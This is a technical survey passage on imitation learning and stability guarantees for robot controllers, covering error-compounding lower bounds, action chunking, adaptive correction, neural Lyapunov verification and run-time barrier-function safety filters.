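Simchowitz and colleagues drop the assumption that the learner knows the machine, and the picture changes completely. Their argument uses two machines with a state of two numbers. With the one free parameter set to 0.4, machine A follows

- next x₁ = 1.4x₁ + 0.6x₂ + u₁
- next x₂ = −0.6x₁ + 0.2x₂ + u₂

and machine B follows

- next x₁ = −0.9x₁ + 0.6x₂ + u₁
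- next x₂ = 0.2x₂ + u₂

Both machines are stable and settle at 0 if nobody acts. Machine A's expert chooses u = (−1.4x₁ − 0.6x₂, 0.6x₁), and machine B's expert chooses u = (0.9x₁ − 0.6x₂, 0). In both cases the next state is (0, 0.2x₂), so the closed loops with the experts are stable too.

Now suppose that x₁ is 0 in every demonstration near the target. Both experts then choose (−0.6x₂, 0), and the recordings from the two machines are identical. A smooth policy that copies them has u₁ ≈ a·x₁ − 0.6x₂ near the target, and the learner has to pick a without any evidence. If x₁ is slightly off, each step multiplies it by 1.4 + a on machine A and by a − 0.9 on machine B. For the deviation to shrink, a must lie between −2.4 and −0.4 on A and between −0.1 and 1.9 on B. These ranges don't overlap, so no value of a works on both machines. The best compromise is a = −0.25, which multiplies the size of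 the deviation by 1.15 per step on either machine, or by about 1.2 million over 100 steps.

Copying an expert can destabilise a machine that would settle by itself. On machine A, a positive x₁ lowers x₂, and the lower x₂ then pulls x₁ back. The demonstrated action −0.6x₂ cancels this pull. The expert makes up for it with −1.4x₁, but the demonstrations never include this term because x₁ is always 0 in them.

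To push the learner off the line x₁ = 0, the full construction starts half of the demonstrations in a separate region, where the right action is a curved function of the state and the expert moves to the target in one step. The learner can only approximate this function from a finite number of demonstrations, so it lands slightly off the target in the x₁ direction.

The resulting theorem covers every algorithm that learns from demonstrations alone and returns a smooth, deterministic policy. For each such algorithm, the family contains a machine and an expert on which its error is at least a constant times

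1.05ᵀ · ε

up to a ceiling, where ε is the error achievable on the expert's own states. The ceiling is lower for policies that are allowed to be steeper or more sharply curved. Adding random noise doesn't help if the noise is the same at every state, and neither does telling the algorithm the cost of each action. More demonstrations reduce ε, but slowly. If four times as many halve it, then a task that is 100 steps longer needs about 17,000 times as many demonstrations for the same final error.

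When Simchowitz and colleagues trained ordinary networks on a system of this kind, error on held-out demonstrations fell during training, but the policy's error when run on the system rose. Random actions did better than every learned policy because the system is stable if left alone. They designed the system as a worst case, so the result doesn't imply that a given robot will behave this way. But it rules out any general guarantee that a stable robot, a stable expert and a good fit to the demonstrations are enough for imitation to succeed.

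If the machine is unstable without the expert, the error can double at every step. No policy learned from the expert's demonstrations alone avoids this in general, whether it is smooth, random or uses memory. The proof requires a state with many dimensions, at least 43 for a task of 100 steps.

### Ways out

The lower bound for stable machines depends on the learner not knowing which machine it has. If it knew it had machine A, it could choose a = −1.4 and eliminate the deviation in one step. More generally, a learner that knows the dynamics can restrict its search to policies that keep the system stable, although the search may take a lot of computation.

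A policy can also avoid this error growth by giving up smoothness or by using more than the current state. Simchowitz and colleagues show this with a one-dimensional system whose next state, for one value of their parameter, is either 1.1x + u or −1.1x + u, and the learner doesn't know which. Any smooth policy behaves like u = kx near 0, so it multiplies a small deviation by k + 1.1 or k − 1.1, and one of these is at least 1.1 in size. A policy with memory can infer the sign from the first response and cancel the deviation. A policy that only counts steps can also succeed by alternating between u = −1.1x and u = 1.1x. One of its first two actions brings the state to 0, and the deviation never exceeds 2.2 times its initial size.

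Choosing between −1.1x and 1.1x by a coin toss at every step also works, in a sense. After ten steps there is a 1 in 1,024 chance that the deviation remains, but in that case it is about 2,700 times as large as at the start. Whether this is an improvement depends on how bad a rare large error is. A deterministic policy without memory can instead switch sign abruptly between ever thinner bands of states around the target. All of these tricks rely on the learner being unsure only of the sign, so they illustrate what the theorem leaves open but do not provide a practical method for controlling a robot.

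The remaining remedy is better data. If the expert's loop is stable and its states at each step spread smoothly over a region in every direction, the running error of ordinary behavioural cloning is at most its training error times a factor proportional to T. One demonstration with x₁ = 0.1 would have distinguished the two machines, because with x₂ = 0 the expert sets u₁ to −0.14 on machine A and 0.09 on machine B. A skilled person who repeats a movement very precisely therefore provides worse data in this respect than someone with a slightly unsteady hand.

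### Why words and chess moves are different

When the actions are words or chess moves, the learner can match the expert exactly, and a different measure of error becomes useful: the probability p that the learner's choice differs from the expert's at a typical expert state. As long as every choice has matched, the two runs are in the same state. The chance of a mismatch somewhere in T steps is at most pT. If each step can cost at most 1, a mismatch costs at most T, so the average extra cost is at most

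pT · T = pT²

With p = 0.0001 and T = 100, the bound is 1 out of a possible 100. It grows with the square of the length instead of exponentially, and it doesn't depend on how sensitive the environment is, since it allows for the worst case after the first mismatch. Simchowitz and colleagues cite later work in which training on the logarithm of the probabilities, as is usual for text, can remove the dependence on length.

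This argument fails for velocities because a learned real number almost never equals the expert's exactly. Simchowitz and colleagues consider functions on the interval from 0 to 1 with slope at most 1. They prove that n noiseless samples are enough to learn such a function to within about 1/n, but the probability of an exact match stays at zero. Rounding the actions to a grid makes exact matches possible, but the rounding error can itself grow exponentially.

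A bound that grows polynomially can still be too weak to be useful. At p = 0.0001 and T = 10,000, the bound equals the largest possible cost, so it guarantees nothing. If mismatches are independent, roughly 63% of runs contain at least one. The theorem also limits how often the learner departs from the expert, but not what it does afterwards. For agents that write text or run commands, a single wrong command can matter more than the average cost.

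### Whether the lower bound applies to NIVF

NIVF and the networks that are stable by design assume that the machine executes the commanded velocity exactly, so the learner knows how the machine responds at every state, including states with no data. This leaves only one possible machine, so the two-machine argument does not apply. These methods allow only vector fields that are stable on that machine, which is much the same remedy that Simchowitz and colleagues describe for known dynamics.

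They follow it only in part, however, because Lyapunov's conditions ensure convergence to the target, not that neighbouring motions stay close together. Suppose the target is at the origin and the velocity is (−1, x₂) while x₁ falls from 5 to 2. A hand that starts at (5, 0) stays on the axis, but one that starts at (5, 0.05) is at about (2, 1) three seconds later, so the gap has grown twentyfold. Half the squared distance to the target falls throughout for both, and both can still end at the target. Stability therefore limits the error at the end of the movement but may allow it to grow exponentially on the way. Contraction by design would rule out this growth where its proof holds.

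The exemption also disappears if the arm doesn't execute the command exactly. Suppose the commanded velocity is (−x − 4y, 4x − y), a spiralling field of the kind that also causes trouble with large time steps. In continuous time with perfect execution, the hand spirals in to the origin. But if the arm takes about 0.1 seconds to adjust to a new command (a first-order lag), the hand spirals outwards, and its distance from the origin doubles roughly every two seconds. The true state now includes the arm's actual velocity, and the learner has no model of how the arm responds to commands.

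Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) note in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that a robot's low-level tracking controller makes the response from the desired position to the actual one incrementally stable. The robot still doesn't execute commands exactly, and the lower bound applies to stable systems whose response the learner doesn't know. A tracking controller therefore doesn't protect against growing errors unless its response is also known or the policy has some other safeguard.

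### Executing several actions before looking again

Many recent robot policies use action chunking, in which the network predicts a sequence of actions and the robot carries out several of them before it reads its sensors again. The usual reasons are smoother motion and time for a large network to compute. Zhang and colleagues prove that chunking can also prevent errors from growing exponentially when the machine is stable by itself.

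During a chunk the actions are fixed, so two runs that receive the same actions move closer together because the machine is stable. An imperfect policy can push them apart only through its response to the state at the start of each chunk. Suppose this response enlarges a gap by a factor of at most 5, and each step without feedback multiplies the gap by 0.9. After 15 steps the gap can still be 1.03 times its earlier size, but after 16 it is at most 0.93 times that size, so the loop is stable. The required chunk length grows with the logarithm of the amplification factor, so doubling the factor to 10 raises the length only from 16 steps to 22.

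The theorem applies when the predicted actions are those some policy would take on some model of the machine, and that policy is stable on that model. The model doesn't have to resemble the real machine. If the chunks are long enough, the squared error over a whole run is at most a constant times the squared error on the demonstrations, however long the task is. Ordinary training doesn't enforce the policy's stability on the model, which Zhang and colleagues list as a limitation.

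They tested the idea on a simulated task from Robomimic in which an arm hangs up a tool. The policy received the full state, so any benefit from chunking could not come from making up for missing information. Executing slightly longer chunks raised the success rate sharply, but predicting long sequences and executing only the first action did not have the same benefit. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot that is unstable without feedback, chunking made the results much worse.

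A robot doesn't react to changes while it executes a chunk of actions. At ten actions a second, a chunk of 16 lasts 1.6 seconds, and if someone moves the cup it is reaching for in that time, the hand keeps going to the old place. A vector field that computes a new velocity at every step has the opposite strengths and weaknesses.

For machines that are unstable without feedback, Zhang and colleagues change the data instead. In half of the demonstrations, they add random noise to the expert's actions but record the action the expert intended, so the recordings show how the expert recovers from small deviations. If the expert's loop is stable and everything is smooth, the squared running error is at most proportional to T times the squared training error. The noise spreads the states most in the directions where errors grow fastest, so it doesn't have to cover every direction. Simchowitz and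 colleagues require more spread than this.

On HalfCheetah, this noise injection did about as well as methods in which the expert repeatedly labels the learner's own states. Recording the noisy actions instead of the intended ones performed very badly at a high noise level. The noise is also a practical problem because a real robot has to shake during the demonstrations, which Zhang and colleagues concede may be undesirable for very dexterous tasks.

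### Correcting for a wrong model

The theorems so far compare the expert and the learner on the same machine. But a robot may carry a load or meet wind that was absent during training. *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning* (Gahlawat, Aboudonia and colleagues, 2025) handles the policy's errors and the model's errors in separate layers.

The upper layer trains the policy to match both the expert's actions on the demonstrated path and their derivatives, which describe how the expert's action would change if the state were slightly different. In the example of the two machines, the derivative with respect to x₁ is −1.4 or 0.9, which is the information missing from the recordings. An expert that is a computer program can provide these derivatives, but a person guiding a robot's arm cannot, at least not directly.

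The lower layer is an adaptive controller. It predicts the next state from the known model, compares the prediction with the sensor measurements, and attributes the difference to an unknown force. After filtering out rapid fluctuations, it commands an action that cancels the estimated force. This layer needs no training data, but it can only cancel effects that the motors can oppose.

The bound on the total error has two parts. With X for the real robot's state under the complete controller, x̂ for the state of the learned policy on the model, and x* for the expert's state on the model,

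‖X − x*‖ ≤ ‖x̂ − x*‖ + ‖X − x̂‖

Imitation training bounds the distance from x̂ to x*, and the bound shrinks roughly in proportion to (log n)/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. The adaptive controller bounds the distance from X to x̂, and more demonstrations don't change that bound. Gahlawat and colleagues average both distances over the random disturbances and starting states, so individual runs can exceed the bounds.

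The guarantee assumes that the model contracts under the expert at a known rate. It also requires a known limit on how fast the unknown forces can grow with the state, everywhere and not just near the data. The demonstrations cannot supply that limit, so it has to come from an engineer's knowledge of the robot. The adaptive controller also needs the learner's runs on the model to stay bounded, which the imitation training doesn't directly ensure. Gahlawat and colleagues therefore state the combined bound relative to the starting states in the data set, not the whole distribution they came from.

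In a simulation with four state variables, a policy was trained on 20 demonstrations and run 100 times with added forces and noise. The policy became unstable when run alone but stayed near the expert when combined with the adaptive controller. This shows that the policy and controller can work together, though the simulated forces were of the kind the theorem assumes.

Aboudonia and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning*, also account for the uncertainty during training. For each demonstrated state, they consider all distributions of states whose root mean square distance from it is within a set radius, and they train the policy against the worst of them. For instance, a radius of 1 centimetre includes a distribution in which the state is 10 centimetres away with a probability of 1% and otherwise matches the demonstration.

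Since nobody recorded what the expert would do at those states, they extrapolate from the expert's action at the demonstrated state, using that action's derivatives. If only the first derivative is available, the error grows with the square of the distance, so the training target is least reliable at the distant states that make a distribution bad. The method also assumes that the known part of the dynamics is linear. An additional term in the training objective penalises unsafe behaviour but, like the penalties in earlier methods, doesn't rule out unsafe paths. The pair tested the method on a simulated drone that had to avoid certain regions.

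### Stopping when the demonstrations no longer settle the action

If the environment can change in any way, no bound on the imitation error is possible, because the demonstrations may contain nothing about the states that the robot now meets. Goel, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Learning When to Stop*, therefore allow the policy to stop mid-task. They require the policy to stop rarely in the environment where it was trained, and to do almost as well as the expert in the new environment until it stops.

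Their method keeps every policy that agrees with all the demonstrations. One of these policies controls the robot, and a small group of the others serves as validators. The computer compares their actions at each state, and the robot continues only while all the validators agree with the policy in control. In the example of the two machines, both experts' policies fit the data. They agree while x₁ is 0 and disagree as soon as it isn't, so the robot would stop before the deviation could grow.

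To choose the validators, the method needs recordings of the expert in the new environment. These have to show only the states, not the actions, as dashcam footage shows other people's driving without their steering commands. The number of validators doesn't depend on the length of the task. With n demonstrations and n of the new recordings, the frequency of stopping in training and the extra cost in the new environment (as a fraction of the largest possible cost) are both at most of the order of

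√(log N / n)

where N is the number of policies the learner can choose from and the expert's policy is one of them. For deterministic policies, this is the best possible rate up to logarithmic factors. The constants are large, however. With 1,000 candidate policies and a 5% chance that the guarantee fails, ensuring that both quantities stay below 10% takes about a million demonstrations.

The experiments used 30. Nobody can list every neural network that fits the data, so Goel and colleagues approximated the set by training several networks independently. The theorem therefore doesn't cover these tests. When the policy stopped, the expert took over. The third column below gives the share of the performance gap between the learner and the expert that this handover closed.

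| Task | Change in the new environment | Gap closed | Training episodes with a stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 40% more mass | 99.8% | 2.4% |
| Crazy Climber | Harder game mode | 98% | 6.2% |
| Freeway | Harder game mode | 89% | 2.4% |
| Space Invaders | Harder game mode | 61% | 3.5% |
| Two-legged walker | Motor torque cut to 40% | 51% | 1.6% |

Choosing the validators carefully clearly mattered only for the pendulum, where it left 0.2% of the gap at a stopping rate of 5% in training, compared with 27% for validators drawn at random. In the other tasks, random validators did about equally well. For the walker, training the validators to disagree with the policy in control on the new recordings mattered more.

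The method did much worse when the change was less obvious. With the walker's torque cut to 60%, or with wind, it closed only 11% to 14% of the gap, and after a single shove at the start it closed none. The states after the shove looked like those in training, so nothing caused the validators to disagree.

Exact agreement between policies is a natural test when the actions are button presses, but it is awkward when they are velocities, because two networks that fit the same data nearly always differ slightly. For policies that choose actions at random, Goel and colleagues sum the differences between the action probabilities along the run and stop when the total exceeds a limit. The guarantee is weaker in that case and needs more data.

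The theorem places no general limit on how often the robot stops in the new environment, and after a large change it may stop in nearly every episode. The theorem also assumes no loss after the stop. This is reasonable for a robot arm over a table, which can stay where it is, but not for a car on a motorway or a drone in the air. The version with a handover assumes instead that an expert can take over at any moment without loss.

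## Checking a trained network: computation and dimension

The theorems on imitation limit an average error over typical runs. A computer can also check one trained network and prove that Lyapunov's conditions hold at every state in a region. This method lets engineers choose almost any form of network. But computing time rises so steeply with the number of state variables that the method has rarely been used with more than a dozen.

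### Search, bound, split

The Taylor check of 2013 cut a region into boxes and bounded the network's output on each. Current programs do much the same with better bounds and faster hardware. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain the procedure for one such program. Suppose the condition to prove is F(x) > 0 at every state x in a region. For a system that moves in steps, F(x) can be L(x) minus the value of L at the next state. The program then works as follows:

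1. It looks for a counterexample by starting at many states in the region and following the slope of F downhill. If it finds a state where F is not positive, the condition is false and the program stops.
2. It computes a number that F provably never falls below in the region. If this number is positive, the proof is complete.
3. Otherwise it cuts the region into two cells and repeats the procedure on each.

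If time runs out first, the result is inconclusive and the condition may be true or false.

The quality of the bound in step 2 decides how many cuts the program needs. Take

F(x) = ReLU(x) − 0.5x + 0.3

for x between −1 and 1. ReLU, a common building block of networks, equals x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. The simplest method bounds each term separately. ReLU(x) is at least 0 and −0.5x is at least −0.5, so F is at least −0.2, which proves nothing. That bound is too low because the two terms take their lowest values at different x. A better method uses the fact that ReLU(x) is never below the line αx, for any α between 0 and 1. With α = 0.5 the terms in x cancel, so F is at least 0.3, which is its true minimum.

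In a large network, the program puts straight lines above and below every curved component and combines these lines layer by layer, from the output back to the input. It can adjust slopes such as α to improve the result. Cutting a region into smaller cells helps because straight lines fit a curve better over a short distance. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of cells at once.

*Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, a 2026 paper, applies the bounds during training. Its training objective covers whole sets of states instead of single points, so the barrier function is valid once training converges and needs no separate check.

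### Certifying the region that motions stay in

Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, train a controller together with a Lyapunov function and then prove the result with bounds of this kind. Earlier methods required L to fall throughout a box and then certified the largest set "L at most c" that fits inside it. Yang and colleagues require less. At every state x in the box, at least one of two statements must hold:

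- L(next x) ≤ (1 − κ)·L(x), and the next state is in the box
- L(x) ≥ ρ

Here κ sets how fast L must fall. The states in the box with L below ρ then form a positively invariant set, and every motion that starts there converges to the target. With κ = 0.1, L falls to less than 1% of its starting value after 44 steps. Because the condition compares L before and after a whole step, the model being checked does not have NIVF's step-size problem.

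The paper gives a simple example in which each step multiplies the state by 0.9, the box is a square from −1 to 1, and L is the squared distance to the centre. The older method certifies only the largest circle that fits in the square, although every motion from the corners also converges. The new condition certifies the whole square. The circle covers 79% of the square, but in six dimensions the older method would certify only the corresponding ball, which fills 8% of the cube.

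During training, a quick gradient search finds states that violate the condition, and the algorithm adds them to the training data. The computer runs the more computationally demanding proof only after training, repeating it for different values of ρ to find the largest certified region. For a simulated quadrotor with six state variables, the older condition never reached the proof stage because the search kept finding violations.

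A check also covers only the region specified in its code. Yang and colleagues found a mistake in the published code of an earlier method. The code was supposed to check a six-dimensional cube, with each coordinate running from −1 to 1, except for a small cube around the target. Instead, it skipped every state with any coordinate between −0.1 and 0.1, which amounts to 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%, of the cube's volume. After its developers corrected the region, the code no longer finished training a controller for this system, a simplified aircraft.

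### Eight states in nine hours

In *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026) use networks whose slope has a built-in limit. They use this limit to derive bounds on curvature, which tighten the bound on each cell. The table compares their results with those of Yang and colleagues. The 2026 times are for checking that L falls, which takes most of the total time for the larger systems.

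| Year | System | State variables | Networks | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Pendulum | 2 | Controller: 4 hidden layers of 8 neurons; L: hidden layers of 16, 16 and 8 | 33 s |
| 2024 | Planar quadrotor | 6 | Controller: 2 hidden layers of 8; quadratic L | 1.1 h |
| 2024 | Planar quadrotor with lidar | 8 | Controller and state estimator: 2 hidden layers of 8 each; quadratic L | 8.9 h |
| 2026 | Pendulum | 2 | L: 2 layers | 0.7 s |
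| 2026 | Cart balancing a pole | 4 | L: 2 layers | 13 s |
| 2026 | Planar quadrotor | 6 | L: 2 layers | 8.4 min |
| 2026 | Industrial arm | 8 | L: 2 layers | 9.5 h |

The two sets of times come from different conditions and regions, so they don't measure how much faster the newer method is. Within the 2026 results, going from four to six states multiplied the time by 38, and going from six to eight multiplied it by 68. Adding layers increased the time much less; a four-layer L for the cart took 78 seconds. An arm with seven joints has 14 state variables (seven angles and seven speeds). If every further pair of variables multiplied the time by another 68, the check would take about 340 years. This is a crude extrapolation from different machines, but it shows why running the program for longer isn't a practical solution.

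Other recent results are in the same range. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) formally verified systems of up to six dimensions, with checks 40 to 10,000 times faster than dReal, an older and widely used solver. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) handled systems with random disturbances in up to five dimensions. *Learning Regions of Attraction for Transverse Feedback Linearization under Controller Singularities* (November 2026) puts the limit of exact verification for neural Lyapunov functions at six to twelve states.

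Wei and colleagues prove that the number of cells can grow exponentially with the number of state variables in the worst case. For n variables on a cube with sides of length 1, a slope of at most 1 and an accuracy of 0.01, their limit is of the order of (100√n)ⁿ cells. If the curvature is also at most 1, bounds that use the curvature lower the limit to (10√n)ⁿ. For eight variables, this reduces the limit from about 4 × 10¹⁹ cells to 4 × 10¹¹, but growth with n is still exponential.

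### Cells and samples in seven dimensions

The time needed to check a regular grid grows exponentially with dimension because the number of cells does. With 100 cells along each axis, a square has 10,000 cells and a seven-dimensional cube has 10¹⁴. A computer that checks a million cells per second would finish the square in a hundredth of a second and the cube in about three years. Real programs need fewer cells because they leave cells large wherever the condition holds by a wide margin. But even halving every axis once splits a seven-dimensional cube into 128 cells.

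Random sampling avoids the grid but can miss large flaws. Suppose the condition fails in a cube-shaped region that spans 30% of each axis. In two dimensions it covers 0.3², or 9%, of the square, and 1,000 random states are practically certain to hit it. In seven dimensions it covers 0.3⁷, or about 0.02%, of the cube. The probability that 1,000 samples all miss it is

(1 − 0.3⁷)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.80

so the test would usually find nothing wrong. Around 13,700 samples would give a 95% chance of finding this flaw. If it spanned only 10% of each axis, the same chance would require about 30 million.

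The verification programs search for flaws by following the slope of F, which is more efficient than random sampling when the slope leads towards a flaw. If a flaw is narrow and surrounded by states with a comfortable margin, there may be no slope leading towards it.

### Certificates for thousands of states

Dimension matters much less when the system has a structure that makes most states redundant. In *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026) certify a network of oscillators with 13,659 states and a traffic network with 1,000. Their certificate is a barrier function, so it does not prove convergence to a target.

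The method requires a monotone system, in which raising any state variable or input never lowers any state variable at the next step. In a traffic model, for example, extra cars on one road now never lead to fewer cars on any road later. If the forbidden set contains one level of traffic, it must also contain every heavier level. To check a whole cell of states, the computer then needs to simulate only the corner with the most cars, because every other state in the cell leads to traffic that is no heavier. Under certain assumptions about the cells, the number of simulations grows only in proportion to the number of variables.

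Robot arms usually lack this property. If a spring-like controller pulls a hand towards a target, moving the hand further to the right makes it accelerate more strongly to the left, so a higher position leads to a lower next velocity. Alavi and colleagues point out that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one, but the resulting bounds may be too wide to be useful. If each step rotates a point in the plane by 45 degrees around the origin, for example, the point stays the same distance from the origin, but the ranges computed separately for its two coordinates widen by 41% at every step.

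Another way to certify a large system is to certify a small one and reuse the result. In *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2025), a verified group can keep its certificates when new members join, as long as the original members' behaviour doesn't depend on them. This condition holds when a car joins the back of a line and the drivers ahead ignore it. The joints of an arm are harder to separate in this way, because moving one joint exerts forces on the others.

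### A probability in place of a proof

Binny and colleagues' method, S²-NNDS, trains a Lyapunov function and a barrier function along with the policy, and replaces the complete check with a statistical one. The training objective penalises violations of the conditions at sampled states, but a wide margin at one state can offset a violation at another, so a low value doesn't guarantee that the conditions hold even at those states. The algorithm therefore adds a sampling loop, like NIVF's, that runs until it finds no more violations.

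After training, Binny and colleagues draw a fresh calibration set of independent states from the workspace. Each state gets a score s(x), the largest amount by which it violates any of the conditions on the two certificates. A score of zero or less means that the state meets them all. The method then applies conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses the scores of past samples to limit the score of a new one. With a confidence of at least 1 − β,

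P(s(x) ≤ p) ≥ 1 − ε

where x is a new random state and p is a high quantile of the calibration scores. The certificates pass if p is zero or less. In the simplest case p is the highest score, and the number N of calibration states has to satisfy (1 − ε)ᴺ ≤ β. For ε = β = 0.01, the levels in the paper's experiments, 459 states without a violation are enough, whatever the number of dimensions.

If the samples are drawn uniformly, 1 − ε = 99% means that the conditions hold on at least 99% of the workspace by volume. The 99% confidence is the chance of drawing a calibration set for which this bound is correct. Neither figure is the probability that a motion reaches the target or avoids an obstacle.

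A network can meet Lyapunov's conditions at almost every state and still fail from most starting points. Let the workspace be a square from −1 to 1, as in the paper's handwriting tests, with the target at the centre. Suppose every velocity points towards the target except in a ring between 0.30 and 0.32 from it, where the velocity points outwards. The ring covers just under 1% of the square, so more than 99% of states meet the conditions for the squared distance. But a hand that starts in the ring or beyond it stops at the ring's outer edge, so only the 7% of starting states within 0.30 of the target lead to it.

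The probability also depends on where new states come from. A robot's motions end up in a few places, such as the area around the target, rather than covering the workspace evenly. If the robot's states are spread evenly over just a tenth of the workspace, the violations may all lie in that tenth, so up to 10% of the states it visits could violate the conditions. If it stays in a hundredth of the workspace, every state it visits could violate them. If someone pushes the hand out of the workspace, the theorem no longer applies.

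Binny and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee is statistical and local, with an unknown region of attraction. This is weaker than a complete check, but it can still be useful for comparing trained networks or finding obvious faults before a longer computation.

### What the algebra leaves out

Guarantees by design require no search over states, because the same few lines of algebra apply in two dimensions and in the 1,682 dimensions of the chemical simulation. A search that cut each of those axes in half once would have about 10⁵⁰⁶ cells to check.

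But most of these designs assume that the robot executes the commanded velocity, while a check can include the motors and the physics. In one test by Yang and colleagues, a pendulum's motor can exert at most a third of the torque needed to hold the pendulum horizontal. The certified region accounts for this limit. A proof that ignored it would be useless, because the motor cannot lift the pendulum directly from hanging to upright.

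Both kinds of guarantee depend on a model of the machine and its surroundings. Wei and colleagues stress that their method does not certify an unknown system. If the real motion differs from the model by a velocity of at most ε(x), they require

∇L · f(x) + ‖∇L‖ ε(x) < 0

where f is the velocity in the model, including the controller's action. The second term allows for the worst possible direction of the error. The proof is exactly as strong as the limit ε(x), which has to come from somewhere else. A measurement that gives the limit with 95% confidence leaves the whole result with at most that confidence.

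Near the target the first term shrinks, and the error term can outweigh it. In their pendulum example, with external torque and friction as disturbances, Wei and colleagues prove only that L falls outside a ball of radius 0.3 around the upright resting state. For a pendulum at rest, that is a tilt of about 17 degrees. The proof shows that the pendulum ends up near upright, but not that it comes to rest there. This is reasonable when an outside force keeps disturbing the machine, but it is weaker than asymptotic stability.

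Alavi and colleagues don't need an explicit model, but they do need a simulator they can query at any state, so their certificate covers the simulator. If a road in the real city is closed and the simulator still sends cars through it, the certificate holds for the simulated city but may not hold for the real one.

Rounding in computer arithmetic leaves a smaller gap. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, point out that many verification methods assume exact real numbers, while the network runs with rounded ones. Rounding can determine whether an input counts as a counterexample when the output is close to the limit of a property. The organisers therefore fixed the software version that evaluates counterexamples and allowed an output error of 0.0001, but did not treat cases within that tolerance as proof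 that a rival tool was wrong. A designer can allow for rounding by requiring L to fall by a margin larger than any rounding error.

### From pixels to objects

The proofs so far mostly assume that the robot's state is known exactly. Yang and colleagues drop this assumption for a quadrotor that measures distances along six laser beams. A second network, the observer, estimates the aircraft's state from these measurements, and the controller uses the estimate. The proof treats the four estimation errors as state variables alongside the four real ones, and shows that all eight converge to their target values. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (2024) uses the same construction. Including the errors makes the guarantee more realistic, but it doubles the dimension and so requires much more computation, because every extra variable multiplies the number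 of cells.

This works because each laser reading can be calculated from the aircraft's height and tilt with a short formula. The computer can include that formula in F and bound it like any other component. Yang and colleagues leave camera images to future work. No comparable formula exists for a picture of a kitchen, because the picture depends on the lamp, the shadows, the pattern on the cup and the other objects on the table.

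A verification program can still prove some properties of a network that takes pictures as input. A typical task in the competition is to determine whether the output stays correct when each pixel in a given picture changes by no more than a small amount. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1, and the cup has a brightness of 0.9 and the table 0.1. If the cup moves sideways by just one pixel, the brightness along its edges changes by 0.8, so a proof for changes of up to 0.02 per pixel doesn't cover the new picture. A proof that allowed every pixel to change by up to 0.8 would cover it, but would also have to cover pictures with no cup, for which there is no correct position.

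A proof that covers all possible pictures still could not recover information that the camera never recorded. A cup 8 centimetres tall at a distance of 40 centimetres appears the same size in a picture from a single camera as a 16-centimetre cup of the same shape at 80 centimetres. If the two pictures are identical, a network that receives only the picture must estimate the same distance for both cups, so at least one estimate is wrong. Extra cameras or several views can resolve this case, but then the proof has to include how the scene produces those views.

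Many learned systems compress the picture into a short list of numbers, called a latent state, and plan with those. This makes the dimension small enough for a check and also allows a stable design. But the proof then shows only that the latent state converges to a target value, not that the hand reaches the cup. If the cup stood in the same place in every training picture, the encoder, the network that compresses the pictures, may record the position of the hand and ignore the cup. If someone then moves the cup 20 centimetres to the left, the latent state still converges as proved, but the hand closes where the cup used to be.

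To extend the latent proof to the room, an engineer would need to show that the latent target corresponds only to scenes in which the hand is at the cup, and that the model of how latent states change matches what happens when the robot moves and the camera takes a new picture. Training reduces both errors on the recorded pictures, but it doesn't bound them for new objects or lighting.

A proven limit on the error of the position estimate would be enough for some tasks. If the estimated target is always within 2 centimetres of the real one, and the hand moves towards the estimate at a speed proportional to the remaining distance, the hand ends up within 2 centimetres of the cup. A conformal test could support such a limit, at the same 99% levels as before, if the errors on 459 independent test pictures were all below 2 centimetres. The result would apply to new pictures drawn in the same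 way as the test pictures, but a different lamp or a glass cup could produce pictures it doesn't cover.

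## Run-time safeguards around large robot policies

Even a small vision-language-action model has hundreds of millions of weights, far more than a verification program can handle. Engineers therefore tend to leave the model unchanged and add a safeguard that checks each action before the robot executes it, and changes the action if necessary. Any guarantee then comes from the safeguard and covers only the rule it enforces.

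### Why designers seldom impose Lyapunov's conditions on large models

Lyapunov's conditions require a known state and a target, but a vision-language-action model receives camera images and has no single target. From the same starting position, "put the mug in the sink" and "put the mug on the shelf" should end in different places. The target also changes within one instruction, because the hand first has to approach the mug and then carry it away. A designer would need a suitable Lyapunov function L for every instruction a user might give, including those nobody thought of during training.

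Pérez-Dattari and colleagues imposed a Lyapunov constraint on flow matching, the method that π0.5, a widely tested model from the company Physical Intelligence, uses to generate actions. But the state in their work was a known list of numbers, and each task had one target. They also point out that an earlier "stable" flow-matching method stabilises only the process that generates an action, so the robot's motion can still be unstable. According to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), most training of large models copies demonstrations, in which safety is at best implicit.

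A safeguard can work with less information because it is meant to ensure positive invariance rather than convergence. To keep a gripper away from a vase, it needs the positions of both but not the purpose of the movement.

### Slowing down before a wall

The usual safeguard uses a barrier function h, which is positive at permitted states, zero on their border and negative at forbidden states. Binny and colleagues train such a function together with the motion, whereas here it acts as a filter on a finished policy. At each step the policy proposes a velocity v̂, and the filter chooses the velocity v that minimises

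‖v − v̂‖²

subject to

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive number. The condition lets h fall, but ever more slowly as it approaches zero. It implies that h(t) is at least h(0)e^(−αt), so a robot that starts at a permitted state stays at permitted states. With a single hazard, the solution is Manek and Kolter's correction with h in place of L and the signs reversed, so the filter removes only motion towards the hazard.

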